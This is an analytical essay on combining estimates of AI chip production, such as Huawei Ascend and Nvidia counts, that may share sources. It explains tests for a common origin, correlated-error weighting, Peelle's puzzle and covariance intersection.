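Huawei's Ascend 910B and the newer 910C are China's leading AI chips. Huawei does not disclose how many it makes, so Epoch AI combines outside estimates. For 2024, it cites the Chinese technology news site 36Kr, SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein and the Financial Times. For 2025, it cites SemiAnalysis and Bernstein again, along with Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department.

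| | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36Kr | 400,000 | | | |
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | | | |
| Bloomberg | | | | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI's synthesis | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure is not in the table because it covers all Ascend chips together. The department put the 2025 total at 200,000, whereas Bernstein's estimates add up to 700,000 and SemiAnalysis's to 805,000.

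For 2024, three of the four estimates of the 910B are within about 12% of one another. The three organisations may have reached similar answers independently, or two may have followed the third. Epoch AI does not give the order in which the estimates appeared or say whether any of them relied on another, so its account cannot show which happened. It knows most of the estimates only through media reports, although SemiAnalysis publishes more detail.

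The figures may also count different things. 36Kr's figure is for shipments, but Epoch AI lists it under production with the others. A company that is building up stock ships fewer chips than it makes. Epoch AI also suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei used processor dies from TSMC and imported memory. If Epoch AI is right, the department's 200,000 and an analyst's 800,000 could both be correct, and the other 600,000 chips would contain foreign parts.

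The Financial Times gave a figure of 200,000 for 910Bs in 2024, and the Commerce Department gave the same figure for all Ascend chips in 2025. Someone reading quickly could mistake this for agreement.

SemiAnalysis and Bernstein seem to agree roughly on the total number of chips for 2025, but their counts imply different computing capacities. Epoch AI rates a 910B at about 0.35 H100s and a 910C at about 0.77. At those ratings, SemiAnalysis's counts come to about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to about 390,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 450,000 to 620,000, which excludes Bernstein's figure.

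The interval excludes it because Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis more, citing its detail and its expertise in semiconductors. That is reasonable, since outsiders can check a detailed estimate more easily than a single number, but detail alone is weak evidence of accuracy. CIA analysts also trusted Curveball partly because his reports were so detailed. Because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI's 600,000 and SemiAnalysis's 653,000 are not separate estimates of 910C production, and averaging them counts SemiAnalysis twice.

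Epoch AI's database can thus have the same role as the review articles in Greenberg's network. Its different editions can also look like different sources. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an earlier edition, gives the same Huawei estimates in nearly the same wording.

A check on another Chinese chip designer, Cambricon, might be circular. Epoch AI estimates from the company's annual report that it sold about 25,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2024. According to press reports, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought about 20,000, which would be 80% of that total. Cambricon disclosed that its largest customer, which many people believe is ByteDance, accounted for 79.1% of its revenue. Epoch AI takes the match between the two percentages as support for its total. But someone who already had a total of 25,000 could have multiplied it by 79.1% and rounded to get the 20,000,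 and then the percentages would match even if the total was wrong. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know how the reporters got the 20,000.

### Tests for a common origin

Publication dates are the easiest thing to check. An analyst cannot have copied a figure that did not exist yet, so dates can rule out one direction of copying. They are less useful for showing that two estimates are independent, because SemiAnalysis sells research to clients, who may see a number long before the public does, and two analysts can rely on the same unpublished source without reading each other's work.

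Identical figures are stronger evidence if their digits are unusual. Suppose the true number is 450,000 and two analysts estimate it independently, each with a standard deviation of 15%. The chance that they publish the same figure depends on how they round:

| Both round to the nearest | Chance of an identical figure | Odds in favour of a common origin |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20% | 5 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 4% | 24 to 1 |
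| 1,000 | 0.4% | 240 to 1 |

The right-hand column assumes that estimates with a common origin always match, and that the researcher initially considered a common origin and independence equally likely. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both gave 450,000 for the 910B, which looks rounded to the nearest 50,000, so the match is weak evidence of a common origin. If Bernstein had also matched SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 for the 910C, independence would be hard to believe. Bernstein's actual figure of 350,000 suggests it did not simply adopt SemiAnalysis's numbers for 2025.

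Identical figures can be a coincidence. You et al. cite two figures of 1.3 million for Amazon's chips. One is Omdia's estimate of all the Trainium and Inferentia chips Amazon deployed in 2024, and the other is their own count of Trainium2 chips at two data centres in January 2026. Researchers should therefore check what each figure covers before comparing them.

Independent estimates should also agree if they are accurate. Two people who count the chairs in a room will get the same number without copying. A researcher who treats every match as suspicious will therefore throw away real confirmation.

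Mistakes help to separate the two explanations, because there is usually one right answer but many wrong ones. With the same standard deviation of 15%, an estimate has about a 5% chance of being at least 25% too high. Two estimates that share all their error will both be that high about 5% of the time, but two independent ones only 0.2% of the time, so finding both that high favours a common origin by 21 to 1. Finding both within 5% of the truth favours a common origin by only about 4 to 1.

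This comparison requires knowing the truth, which may take years, but researchers can recognise some mistakes immediately. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so the number of packages was 3 million. If two analysts both publish a figure of 6 million packages, they have probably both misread Huang. This would not show that either had copied the other, but their estimates share the same error either way, so the margin of error is the same.

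Forged documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger contained mistakes of this kind, such as a reference to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Any report that repeated the wrong weekday would almost certainly have come from the documents. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* describes two CIA reports on the supposed deal, from October 2001 and February 2002. The second added details, including what was said to be the text of the agreement, so it could have looked like further confirmation. But both reports came from the same foreign service, and the CIA later concluded that the reporting was based on the forgeries.

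Britain made a similar claim about Iraq and African uranium in September 2002, but the similarity was not enough to establish that the British had also relied on the forgeries. *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that an official British inquiry found that the government had intelligence from several different sources and judged it credible. That finding concerned Iraq's attempts to buy uranium, not whether a deal took place.

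Revisions can also reveal a link. If one analyst cuts an estimate by 30% and another makes the same cut a week later, without any public news in between, the second probably relies on the first or on the same informant. Matching revisions are less suspicious when they follow a public disclosure. You et al. estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Anyone who then moved to 1.4 million was responding to the same good evidence. Other publications that had given 2.5 million before the disclosure would be stronger evidence of a link, because they would have shared a large mistake.

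None of these tests can prove that two estimates are independent. Analysts can rephrase, round or slightly adjust a borrowed number, which removes the matching digits but keeps almost all of the error. The most direct test is to ask each analyst what they counted and where the number came from.

### Recording where a claim came from

Intelligence services try to preserve this information from the start. Many grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. In NATO's system, the best number means that other sources have confirmed the information. An analyst should assign it only if the confirmation has a different origin, so the grade's accuracy depends on how well the analyst knows the sources.

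After the Curveball affair, Defense HUMINT began to reissue a fabricator's old reports with a warning attached, so analysts no longer had to remember the warning. The CIA's director also started work on procedures to link original reports electronically to later warnings and corrections. At the time, the agencies still had no system for tracing which finished assessments had relied on a given report, so it was difficult to correct them all. Since 2007, US rules have required analysts to cite the sources of their finished assessments and describe the quality of those sources.

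*Micropublications* proposes something similar for science, a standard format for recording a claim with its evidence so that a reader could follow the claim through a citation network to the original data and methods. For a chip estimate, the record would need to state who first produced the number, when, whether it counts chips made or shipped, and which earlier estimates went into it. Readers could then compare Huawei's estimates without guessing what the Commerce Department had counted.

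Engineers face the same problem in networks of sensors. Suppose a radar station measures a ship's position with a standard deviation of 100 metres and sends the result to a second station, which has no data of its own on the ship and sends the result back. If the first station averages the two as if they were independent measurements, it will calculate a standard deviation of 71 metres, although it has received no new information. After ten such exchanges it will calculate about 3 metres, but the true standard deviation will still be 100 metres.

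A measurement can also arrive twice without going in a circle. Suppose station A sends its measurement to stations B and C. Each averages it with a measurement of its own and sends the result to station D, which averages the two results. If the original measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and D treats the two results as independent, D will calculate a standard deviation of 50 metres for its average. The correct figure is 61 metres, because A's measurement makes up half of D's average and B's and C's make up a quarter each.

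Engineers can prevent this by attaching an identifier to each measurement. If B and C also pass on the original measurements, D can detect that it has received A's twice and give all three equal weight. The standard deviation is then 58 metres, which is both correct and better than before. In a large network, though, the lists of identifiers become long, and a station that has kept only an average cannot separate it into its parts. Likewise, an analyst who adjusts a chip count after reading a competitor's, without recording the original number, cannot later separate the two estimates.

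## Combining estimates that share sources

A researcher who has traced several chip counts to their sources still needs to combine them into a single estimate with a margin of error. Averaging the counts is easier than working out how much better the average is than a single count, because the improvement depends on how much of their error the counts share.

### Weighting by precision

The usual rule is inverse-variance weighting. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and each estimate gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance:

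combined estimate = Σ (xᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ (1 / uᵢ²)

1 / u²(combined) = Σ (1 / uᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is an estimate and uᵢ its standard deviation. Suppose one group counts 4.4 million chips with a standard deviation of 0.4 million, and another counts 3.6 million with a standard deviation of 0.8 million. The more precise count gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 4.24 million, with a standard deviation of 0.36 million.

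Lyons, Gibaut and Clifford (1988) point out in *How to Combine Correlated Estimates of a Single Physical Quantity* that these formulas apply only when the errors are uncorrelated. The estimates must also be right on average, and their stated errors must be accurate, because a group that understates its error gets extra weight.

Percentage errors cause a further problem. Suppose two equally good methods give 3.2 and 4.8 million chips, each with an error of 20%. In absolute terms the errors are 0.64 and 0.96 million, so the lower count gets 69% of the weight and the combined estimate is 3.7 million instead of 4.0 million. The lower count gets more weight only because its error is calculated from a smaller number. *The bias of the unbiased estimator* (2014) examines a remedy from particle physics, which is to recalculate the errors from the combined value and repeat until the weights settle.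 For chip counts, working with logarithms is simpler. The two counts then have equal weight and combine to 3.9 million.

### The effective number of sources

Now take three estimates of 4.0 million chips, each with a standard deviation of 20%, or 0.8 million. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.8/√3, or 0.46 million, and a 90% interval of plus or minus 0.76 million. If every pair has the same correlation r, the propagation law gives the average of n estimates a variance of

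u² × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

At a correlation of 0.7, the interval is plus or minus 1.18 million. A single estimate would give plus or minus 1.32 million, so adding the other two narrows the interval by only about 11 percent.

The effective number of sources expresses this as a count. It is the number of fully independent estimates that would give the same precision. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They set the variance after consulting n equally correlated experts equal to the variance after consulting m independent ones, then solved for m:

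effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

For the three estimates, this is 3/2.4, or 1.25. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand reports are equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones, and the interval can never be narrower than plus or minus 1.10 million. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds on the equivalent number of independent reports remarkably low.

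The value of a fourth estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether it shares sources with the other three. If it has the same correlation of 0.7 with them, it narrows the interval only from 1.18 million to 1.16 million. If it is equally precise but independent of them, it raises the effective number of estimates from 1.25 to 2.25 and narrows the interval to 0.88 million. It should then get 44% of the weight, more than twice as much as any of the others.

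Correlation can also arise when analysts read each other's work before they publish. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, models experts who each average their own forecast with the forecasts they have seen, and a decision-maker who then averages the results. In one example, three experts start with forecasts of 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. If the expert who said 5 talks to both others, but they don't talk to each other, the three report 3, 3 and 4. The average rises to 3.33 because the best-connected expert's forecast now counts more.

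Fernandes finds that star-shaped networks, in which everyone talks to one central expert, cause the greatest loss of precision among sparsely connected groups. Suppose eleven firms make independent chip counts of equal quality. Ten of them then read only the eleventh, a well-known firm that reads all ten. In his model, the well-known firm's original count gets 46% of the weight, and the eleven published counts together are about as precise as four independent ones.

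If instead the firms form a ring and each reads two others, every original count keeps the same weight and the average loses no precision. But each published figure is already an average of three counts, so a user who treats the eleven figures as independent will understate the standard deviation of their average by a factor of about 1.7.

### The best linear combination

Real estimates rarely have equal errors and equal correlations. The general method needs a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each estimate. The variances are on the diagonal, and the covariance of each pair is where its row and column cross. Lyons and colleagues look for weights that add up to one and make the variance of the combined estimate as small as possible. The solution is

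w = E⁻¹1 / (1ᵀE⁻¹1)

u²(combined) = 1 / (1ᵀE⁻¹1)

where w is the list of weights, E the covariance matrix, E⁻¹ its inverse and 1 a column of ones. Physicists call the result the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE. For two estimates A and B, the weight of B is

w_B = (u_A² − r u_A u_B) / (u_A² + u_B² − 2 r u_A u_B)

and A gets the rest. At a correlation of zero, this is the inverse-variance rule.

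The calculation is simpler when all pairs have the same covariance and no weight is negative. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) shows that, for two measurements, the researcher can then calculate the weights from only the independent parts of the errors and add the common part at the end. In the example with three estimates, the common part has a standard deviation of 0.67 million and each independent part 0.44 million. Averaging reduces the independent part to 0.25 million but does not change the common part, so the total standard deviation is 0.72 million, the same as before.

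Lyons and colleagues tried the method on the lifetime of a short-lived particle, which one experiment had measured in four ways from overlapping sets of decays. The four results ranged from 8.9 to 11.9, in units of 10⁻¹³ seconds. To find the covariances, they simulated the experiment 100 times with the same overlaps and analysed each simulation in all four ways. The combined lifetime was 11.2, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If they had treated the four results as independent, they would have calculated a standard deviation of about 0.75.

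A chip researcher can estimate the covariance between a revenue-based and a packaging-based chip count by simulating them together. In each draw, the program calculates both counts from the same randomly drawn product mix. The covariance of the results across draws then goes into the matrix used to combine the estimates.

### Negative weights and Peelle's puzzle

The weight w_B is negative when r is larger than u_A/u_B, where A is the more precise estimate. The combined value then lies outside the range of the two estimates, which can be correct even though it looks like a mistake.

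In the borderline case, analyst B adjusts analyst A's count by guesswork, which adds noise but no information. The covariance of the two counts then equals A's variance, r equals u_A/u_B, and B's count correctly gets zero weight.

A negative weight on B makes sense only if the shared error affects B more strongly than A. Suppose a company shipped 4.0 million chips. Researcher A knows half of the total from a company disclosure and estimates the other half by dividing the revenue from it by an average price. Researcher B missed the disclosure and divides all the revenue by the same price. If the price is low enough to make B's count 10% too high, A's count will be only 5% too high. A gets 4.2 million and B gets 4.4 million, both above the true total.

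The gap between the two counts measures the price error, and the formula uses that gap to correct A. With a price error of 20% and an independent error of 0.1 million for each researcher, the weights are 1.83 for A and −0.83 for B. The combined count is 4.03 million, with a standard deviation of 0.21 million, compared with 0.41 million for A alone.

Lyons and colleagues warn that large weights of opposite sign can make the result very inaccurate if the matrix is slightly wrong. Here, if the researchers' independent errors were really 0.3 million each, the combined count would have a standard deviation of 0.61 million, almost three times the stated value and more than the 0.50 million for A alone.

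The true value often lies outside the range of two estimates, especially when their errors are strongly correlated. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, simulated pairs of estimates, one with a standard deviation about a third larger than the other. The true value fell between the two estimates half the time when the errors were independent, but only 14% of the time when their correlation was 0.9.

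Peelle's puzzle, from a 1987 memorandum on nuclear data, shows how the same formula can go wrong. Two readings of the same quantity are 1.5 and 1.0. Each has an independent error of 10% and a fully shared error of 20%, so their correlation is 0.8. The standard calculation gives the higher reading a weight of −0.24, so the combined estimate is about 0.88, lower than either reading.

If the numbers are millions of chips and the shared 20% comes from a price that both analysts used, the calculation assigns a shared error of 0.3 million to the higher count and 0.2 million to the lower one. In the calculation, the gap between them therefore becomes evidence that the price was too low, as in the example of A and B, and the result moves down. But a wrong price multiplies both counts by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the gap contains no information about the price.

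The effect comes mainly from incorrectly constructed covariance matrices, according to *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* (2019). *Bias-free model fitting of correlated data in interferometry* (2021) describes the same problem in astronomy, when several measurements are calibrated with the same uncertain quantity. For a single unknown value, *Towards reliable uncertainties in IR interferometry* (2019) gives an easy remedy, which is to calculate the covariances from the average of the readings instead of from each reading separately. Both readings then have the same absolute error and the same weight. Nisius gets 1.25 this way, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Working with logarithms gives nearly the same answer, 1.22.

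Even the corrected average is suspect. If the shared error cannot explain the gap between the two readings, the independent errors must. But two readings with independent errors of 10% should almost never differ by half. Nisius puts the probability at 0.5% and considers any combination of this pair questionable. When two chip counts differ this much, the most likely explanation is that the analysts counted different things, such as production and shipments.

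Before accepting a negative weight, a researcher should ask how much a 10% error in the shared input would change each estimate. If it would change both by the same percentage, the negative weight comes from a badly built matrix. If it would change one much more, as with the partly disclosed count, the extrapolation may be sound. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) calls such extrapolation entirely sensible but warns that it is sensitive to the assumed errors and correlations. There is often little to gain from extrapolating. In Peelle's example, by the standard calculation, including the higher reading reduces the error by only 2%, so dropping it would lose almost nothing.

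### Calculating correlations from provenance

The covariance matrix has to come from somewhere, and for chip counts nobody has a long record of past errors from which to calculate it. The map of shared inputs between the three routes offers another way. The researcher writes the relative error of each estimate as a sum of errors in named sources plus a part of its own:

eᵢ = aᵢ₁s₁ + aᵢ₂s₂ + … + oᵢ

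Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the source errors, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and independent of one another. The coefficient aᵢₖ is the percentage by which estimate i changes if source k is wrong by one standard deviation, and oᵢ is the estimate's own error. The matrix follows directly:

variance of estimate i = Σₖ aᵢₖ² + variance of oᵢ

covariance of estimates i and j = Σₖ aᵢₖ aⱼₖ

A source contributes to a covariance only if it affects both estimates. If it raises one and lowers the other, the contribution is negative.

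Suppose a researcher has a revenue-based estimate of 5.0 million Nvidia chips and a packaging-based estimate of 5.6 million. The effects below are illustrative:

| Source of error | Effect on revenue-based estimate | Effect on packaging-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | 10% | 0 |
| Product mix | 5% | 10% |
| Capacity report | 0 | 10% |
| Analyst house | 8% | 10% |
| Own error | 6% | 10% |
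| Total standard deviation | 15% | 20% |

A mistake about the product mix moves both estimates in the same direction. A researcher who assumes too many older chips will divide revenue by too low a price and will also assume too many packages per wafer, since Blackwell packages are larger than older ones. Both estimates also use data from the same research firm, which supplies the price list and Nvidia's share of packaging capacity. If the firm overestimates Nvidia's shipments, it will tend to publish prices that are too low, because its prices and shipment estimates have to be consistent with Nvidia's reported revenue, and to overestimate Nvidia's share of packaging capacity.

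The revenue-based estimate has a variance of 225 squared percentage points, and the packaging-based estimate has a variance of 400. Their covariance is 5 × 10 + 8 × 10, or 130, so their correlation is 130/(15 × 20), or 0.43. The packaging-based estimate therefore gets 26% of the weight. Combining the estimates on the logarithmic scale gives 5.15 million, with a standard deviation of 14.2% and a 90% interval of 4.1 to 6.5 million. This standard deviation is less than one percentage point below the 15% of the revenue-based estimate alone. Assuming independence would have given 12%.

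The researcher can also use the model to decide what to investigate next. Finding packaging figures from a source unconnected to the analyst house would reduce the combined error to 12.4%, while halving the error in the chip price would reduce it to 12.2%. Either would help far more than another report from the same house.

Calculating the matrix from source errors also guarantees that its correlations can all be true at once. Someone who guesses correlations pair by pair can easily choose values that cannot. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Guessing 0.3 for that pair would give some combinations of the three estimates a negative variance, which is impossible.

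The calculated correlation between two estimates accounts only for the shared sources that someone has listed. If both also depend on an unlisted source, such as an unpublished remark by an Nvidia executive, the calculated correlation is too low, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error.

### Weights by judgment and results over a range

Few researchers who compare chip estimates calculate weights from a matrix. They average the figures or favour the source they trust most, as Epoch AI does with SemiAnalysis on Huawei. Fernandes notes that the simple average has become popular among forecasters because the covariances are usually unknown or costly to estimate. This costs surprisingly little precision, as the two estimates of Nvidia's chips show:

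| Weight of the packaging-based estimate | Error if the researcher assumes independence | Error at the correlation of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 26% (best combination) | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| 36% (inverse variance) | 12.0% | 14.3% |
| 50% (simple average) | 12.5% | 14.9% |

Every set of weights in the table gives an error between 14% and 15%. Ignoring the correlation understates the error by up to a sixth, whichever row the researcher uses. It is therefore reasonable to set the weights by judgment and focus on estimating the covariances. The propagation law gives the error for any set of weights that adds up to one.

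When setting weights by hand, analysts should account for doubts about an estimate by either increasing its standard deviation or lowering its weight, because doing both penalises it twice. They should also split one weight among reports with the same origin, so that a figure doesn't gain influence each time somebody repeats it.

Experts can also estimate the correlations. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of eliciting them and found that asking for the correlation directly gave the most accurate answers, which also varied less. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging several experts' answers helps more than questioning one expert by several methods, and that selecting the experts who do best individually helps most.

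The source-error model is still needed despite these results, because a critic cannot check a correlation stated on its own. An analyst's direct estimate of the correlation can in turn help improve the model. If an analyst who knows the industry puts the correlation between the routes at 0.7 and the model gives 0.43, the next step is to look for a shared source that the model lacks.

Whatever the method, the correlation remains uncertain, so researchers should report results for a range of values. They should choose the weights once and keep them fixed. The table compares this with recalculating the best weights for every correlation:

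| Correlation | 90% interval, weights fixed at 26%, millions | 90% interval, weights recalculated, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 to 6.3 | 4.3 to 6.3 |
| 0.43 | 4.1 to 6.5 | 4.1 to 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 to 6.6 | 3.9 to 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 to 6.7 | 3.7 to 5.9 |

The interval widens steadily as the correlation increases if the weights are fixed, but recalculating them makes it narrow again above 0.75, where the packaging-based estimate gets a negative weight. The researcher would then be claiming more confidence at 0.9 than at 0.7, even though the correlation was only a guess.

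Reporting the correlation at which the conclusion changes is often more useful to readers than a table. Suppose Nvidia's customers together declare 4.1 million chips. With the fixed weights, this total is below the interval if the correlation is less than about 0.36 and inside it otherwise. Anyone who calls the declaration suspicious then has to argue that the two routes share little enough to keep the correlation below that value. A researcher who can't defend even a range of correlations needs a rule that is valid for any correlation, such as covariance intersection.

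Varying only the correlation still understates the uncertainty. Nisius advises physicists to vary their assumptions source by source, and sometimes to vary the size of an error instead of its correlation. If the analyst house's bias is twice as large as the researcher assumed, the correlation rises to 0.68, and each route's error also exceeds the stated 15% or 20%. The best combination then has an error of 20.3%, whereas changing the correlation alone could not raise it above 15%. If the house has no bias, the best combination has an error of 11.3%.

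### Why scatter does not reveal a common error

Researchers in many fields look at how much their estimates disagree to check whether the stated errors are large enough. The usual test statistic is

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / uᵢ²

where x̄ is the weighted average. If the errors are independent and honestly stated, chi-square is n − 1 on average. When it is much larger, one common repair is to multiply all the stated errors by the square root of χ²/(n − 1). Another is a random-effects model, which gives each estimate an additional independent error and calculates its size from the excess disagreement.

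Both repairs work only when the estimates disagree, and an error they all share doesn't make them disagree. Suppose three analysts use a price that is 25% too high and estimate 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 million chips when the true number is 5.0 million. With stated errors of 0.8 million each, chi-square is 0.03, whereas independent errors would give 2 on average. The estimates pass the test, the random-effects model adds no variance, and the stated errors stay the same. Someone who replaced the stated errors with the observed scatter would report a standard deviation of 0.06 million for an average that is 1 million too low.

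The more error the estimates share, the more consistent they look. If the errors in every pair of n estimates have the same correlation r, the average value of chi-square is (n − 1)(1 − r). When r is 0.7, the average for three estimates is 0.6. A test designed to raise a false alarm once in 20 times would then raise an alarm only about once in 20,000 times.

Lyons and colleagues use a version of the test that includes the full covariance matrix, which stops correlated estimates from passing too easily. This version is the right way to check whether such estimates are consistent, but like any comparison between estimates, it cannot detect an error that affects all of them equally.

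*Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* recommends searching for hidden errors only if the data still disagree after the evaluator has corrected them and removed outliers. This would be a poor rule for chip counts, because estimates tend to agree when most of their error comes from a shared price or report, and the evaluator would then not search for it.

Very close agreement can be a sign of correlated errors. If the three analysts' errors of 0.8 million were independent, counts as close as 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 million would occur less than 2% of the time. One estimate of the correlation is 1 − χ²/(n − 1), which gives 0.98 here. This is unreliable with so few counts, because three independent ones would produce a value above 0.7 about a quarter of the time. The analysts may also have overstated their errors, which would make the counts agree more closely than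 expected even without correlation.

Scatter over time can also understate the uncertainty in a comparison. Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers were higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by 8.5% on average. The scatter of the four gaps suggests that this average is uncertain by only about 2 percentage points. But the counts rest on a price of $17,000 to $22,000 per wafer, a range that implies a standard deviation of about 8% in the price, and an error in a price shared by all four quarters would hardly add to the scatter.

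The spread of estimates is more useful when researchers group them by source. Suppose four counts of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 million all use one firm's prices, and two counts of 4.7 and 4.9 million are based on the power supply of data centres. Averaging all six gives 4.3 million, which is closer to the price-based counts because there are more of them. Averaging within each group first gives 4.0 and 4.8 million, with a midpoint of 4.4 million. The gap of 0.8 million between the groups is far larger than the spread within either, so the estimates in at least one group probably share an error. To find out which, researchers need a figure that depends on neither the prices nor the power data, such as a company's own count.

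## Combining estimates when their correlation is unknown

A researcher may suspect that two chip counts share sources but not know how much of their error is common. Covariance intersection combines such estimates without a figure for the correlation, and it does not overstate precision as long as each estimate's own error is not understated. Julier and Uhlmann proposed the rule in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997). Engineers use it mainly in sensor networks, where estimates circulate until nobody can trace which measurements went into them.

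### The rule

Take two estimates a and b with covariance matrices A and B. Each estimate can be a single number or a list, such as the counts of several chip models. The combined covariance matrix C and the combined estimate c are

C⁻¹ = w A⁻¹ + (1 − w) B⁻¹

c = C (w A⁻¹ a + (1 − w) B⁻¹ b)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The usual rule for independent estimates adds A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ in full, whereas covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them. If both estimates contain the same earlier estimate, it therefore counts only once, because w and 1 − w add up to one. Two radar stations that pass one measurement back and forth would keep its standard deviation at 100 metres, however often they exchanged it.

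At w = 0.5, the combined estimate is the same as under independence, but every standard deviation is larger by a factor of √2.

The guarantee holds for any w, so the researcher can choose the one that gives the smallest stated error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) mentions two common criteria. One minimises the trace of C, which is the sum of the variances. The other minimises the logarithm of its determinant, which for two quantities makes the region of likely values as small as possible. Someone who cares only about the total can minimise its variance instead. The choice of w should depend on the stated errors and not on the counts, because otherwise a researcher could pick the w that gives the most convenient answer.

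### A second report of the same total

For a single number, the first formula becomes

1/u² = w/u_A² + (1 − w)/u_B²

where u_A and u_B are the two standard deviations and u is the combined one. An average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so the best choice is to give the more precise estimate all the weight. Suppose one report puts the world total at 22 million H100-equivalents with a standard deviation of 3 million, and another at 19 million with 4 million. At w = 0.5, the stated standard deviation would be 3.4 million, which is worse than using the first report alone. The second report adds nothing.

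This is less wasteful than it sounds, because the second report may be only the first one adjusted by guesswork. A rule that is safe for every correlation must be safe in that case too.

If the reports are equally precise, covariance intersection gives the same standard deviation for every weight w. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent would reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

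### Hopper and Blackwell

The rule becomes useful when the estimates cover several quantities and each is more precise about a different one. Suppose two researchers estimate how many Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia has sold. One knows Hopper well and estimates 4.0 million Hopper chips and 2.4 million Blackwell chips, with standard deviations of 0.2 million and 0.6 million. The other knows Blackwell well and estimates 4.6 million Hopper chips and 3.0 million Blackwell chips, with standard deviations of 0.6 million and 0.2 million. Within each estimate, the errors for the two generations are uncorrelated, but nobody knows how the two researchers' errors are related.

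| w | Hopper (standard deviation) | Blackwell (standard deviation) | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 (0.20) | 2.40 (0.60) | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 4.02 (0.23) | 2.85 (0.35) | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 4.06 (0.27) | 2.94 (0.27) | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 4.15 (0.35) | 2.98 (0.23) | 0.41 |
| 0 | 4.60 (0.60) | 3.00 (0.20) | 0.63 |

Both criteria for choosing w give w = 0.5. The combined estimate is then (4.06, 2.94), with a standard deviation of 0.27 on each count. Assuming independence would give the same counts but a standard deviation of 0.19.

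The combined estimate of the Hopper count is less certain than the first researcher's own, which had a standard deviation of 0.20, because the combination estimates both generations at once. The first researcher's estimate is therefore better for anyone who needs only the Hopper count. For the total, the combination reduces the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.38.

Taking the Hopper count from the first researcher and the Blackwell count from the second is simpler and does almost as well here. It gives (4.0, 3.0), and the total has a standard deviation of at most 0.40.

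Covariance intersection helps more when neither estimate is precise for any single entry. A packaging-based estimate might be accurate for the total number of chips but not the mix, so that an overcount of Hopper goes with an undercount of Blackwell. Say each generation has a standard deviation of 0.45 million and the correlation between the two errors is −0.8. A revenue-based estimate might have the right mix but an uncertain price level, which gives the same standard deviations with a correlation of +0.8. Neither estimate is better for either generation, because all four standard deviations are equal. Covariance intersection at w = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of both generations to 0.27 million, whatever the correlation between the two estimates' errors. The total is again an exception, since its standard deviation is 0.28 million in the packaging-based estimate alone and 0.38 million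 in the combination.

### Why the result never overstates precision

The argument takes only a few lines. Choose any quantity of interest, such as the Hopper count or the total. The error in its combined estimate is p + q, where p comes from the first estimate and q from the second. For any w between 0 and 1,

p²/w + q²/(1 − w) − (p + q)² = ((1 − w)p − wq)² / (w(1 − w))

The right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative. Averaging over the possible errors gives

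average of (p + q)² ≤ (average of p²)/w + (average of q²)/(1 − w)

The upper limit depends on the size of each error but not on their correlation. With the covariance intersection weights, this limit equals the variance that the rule gives.

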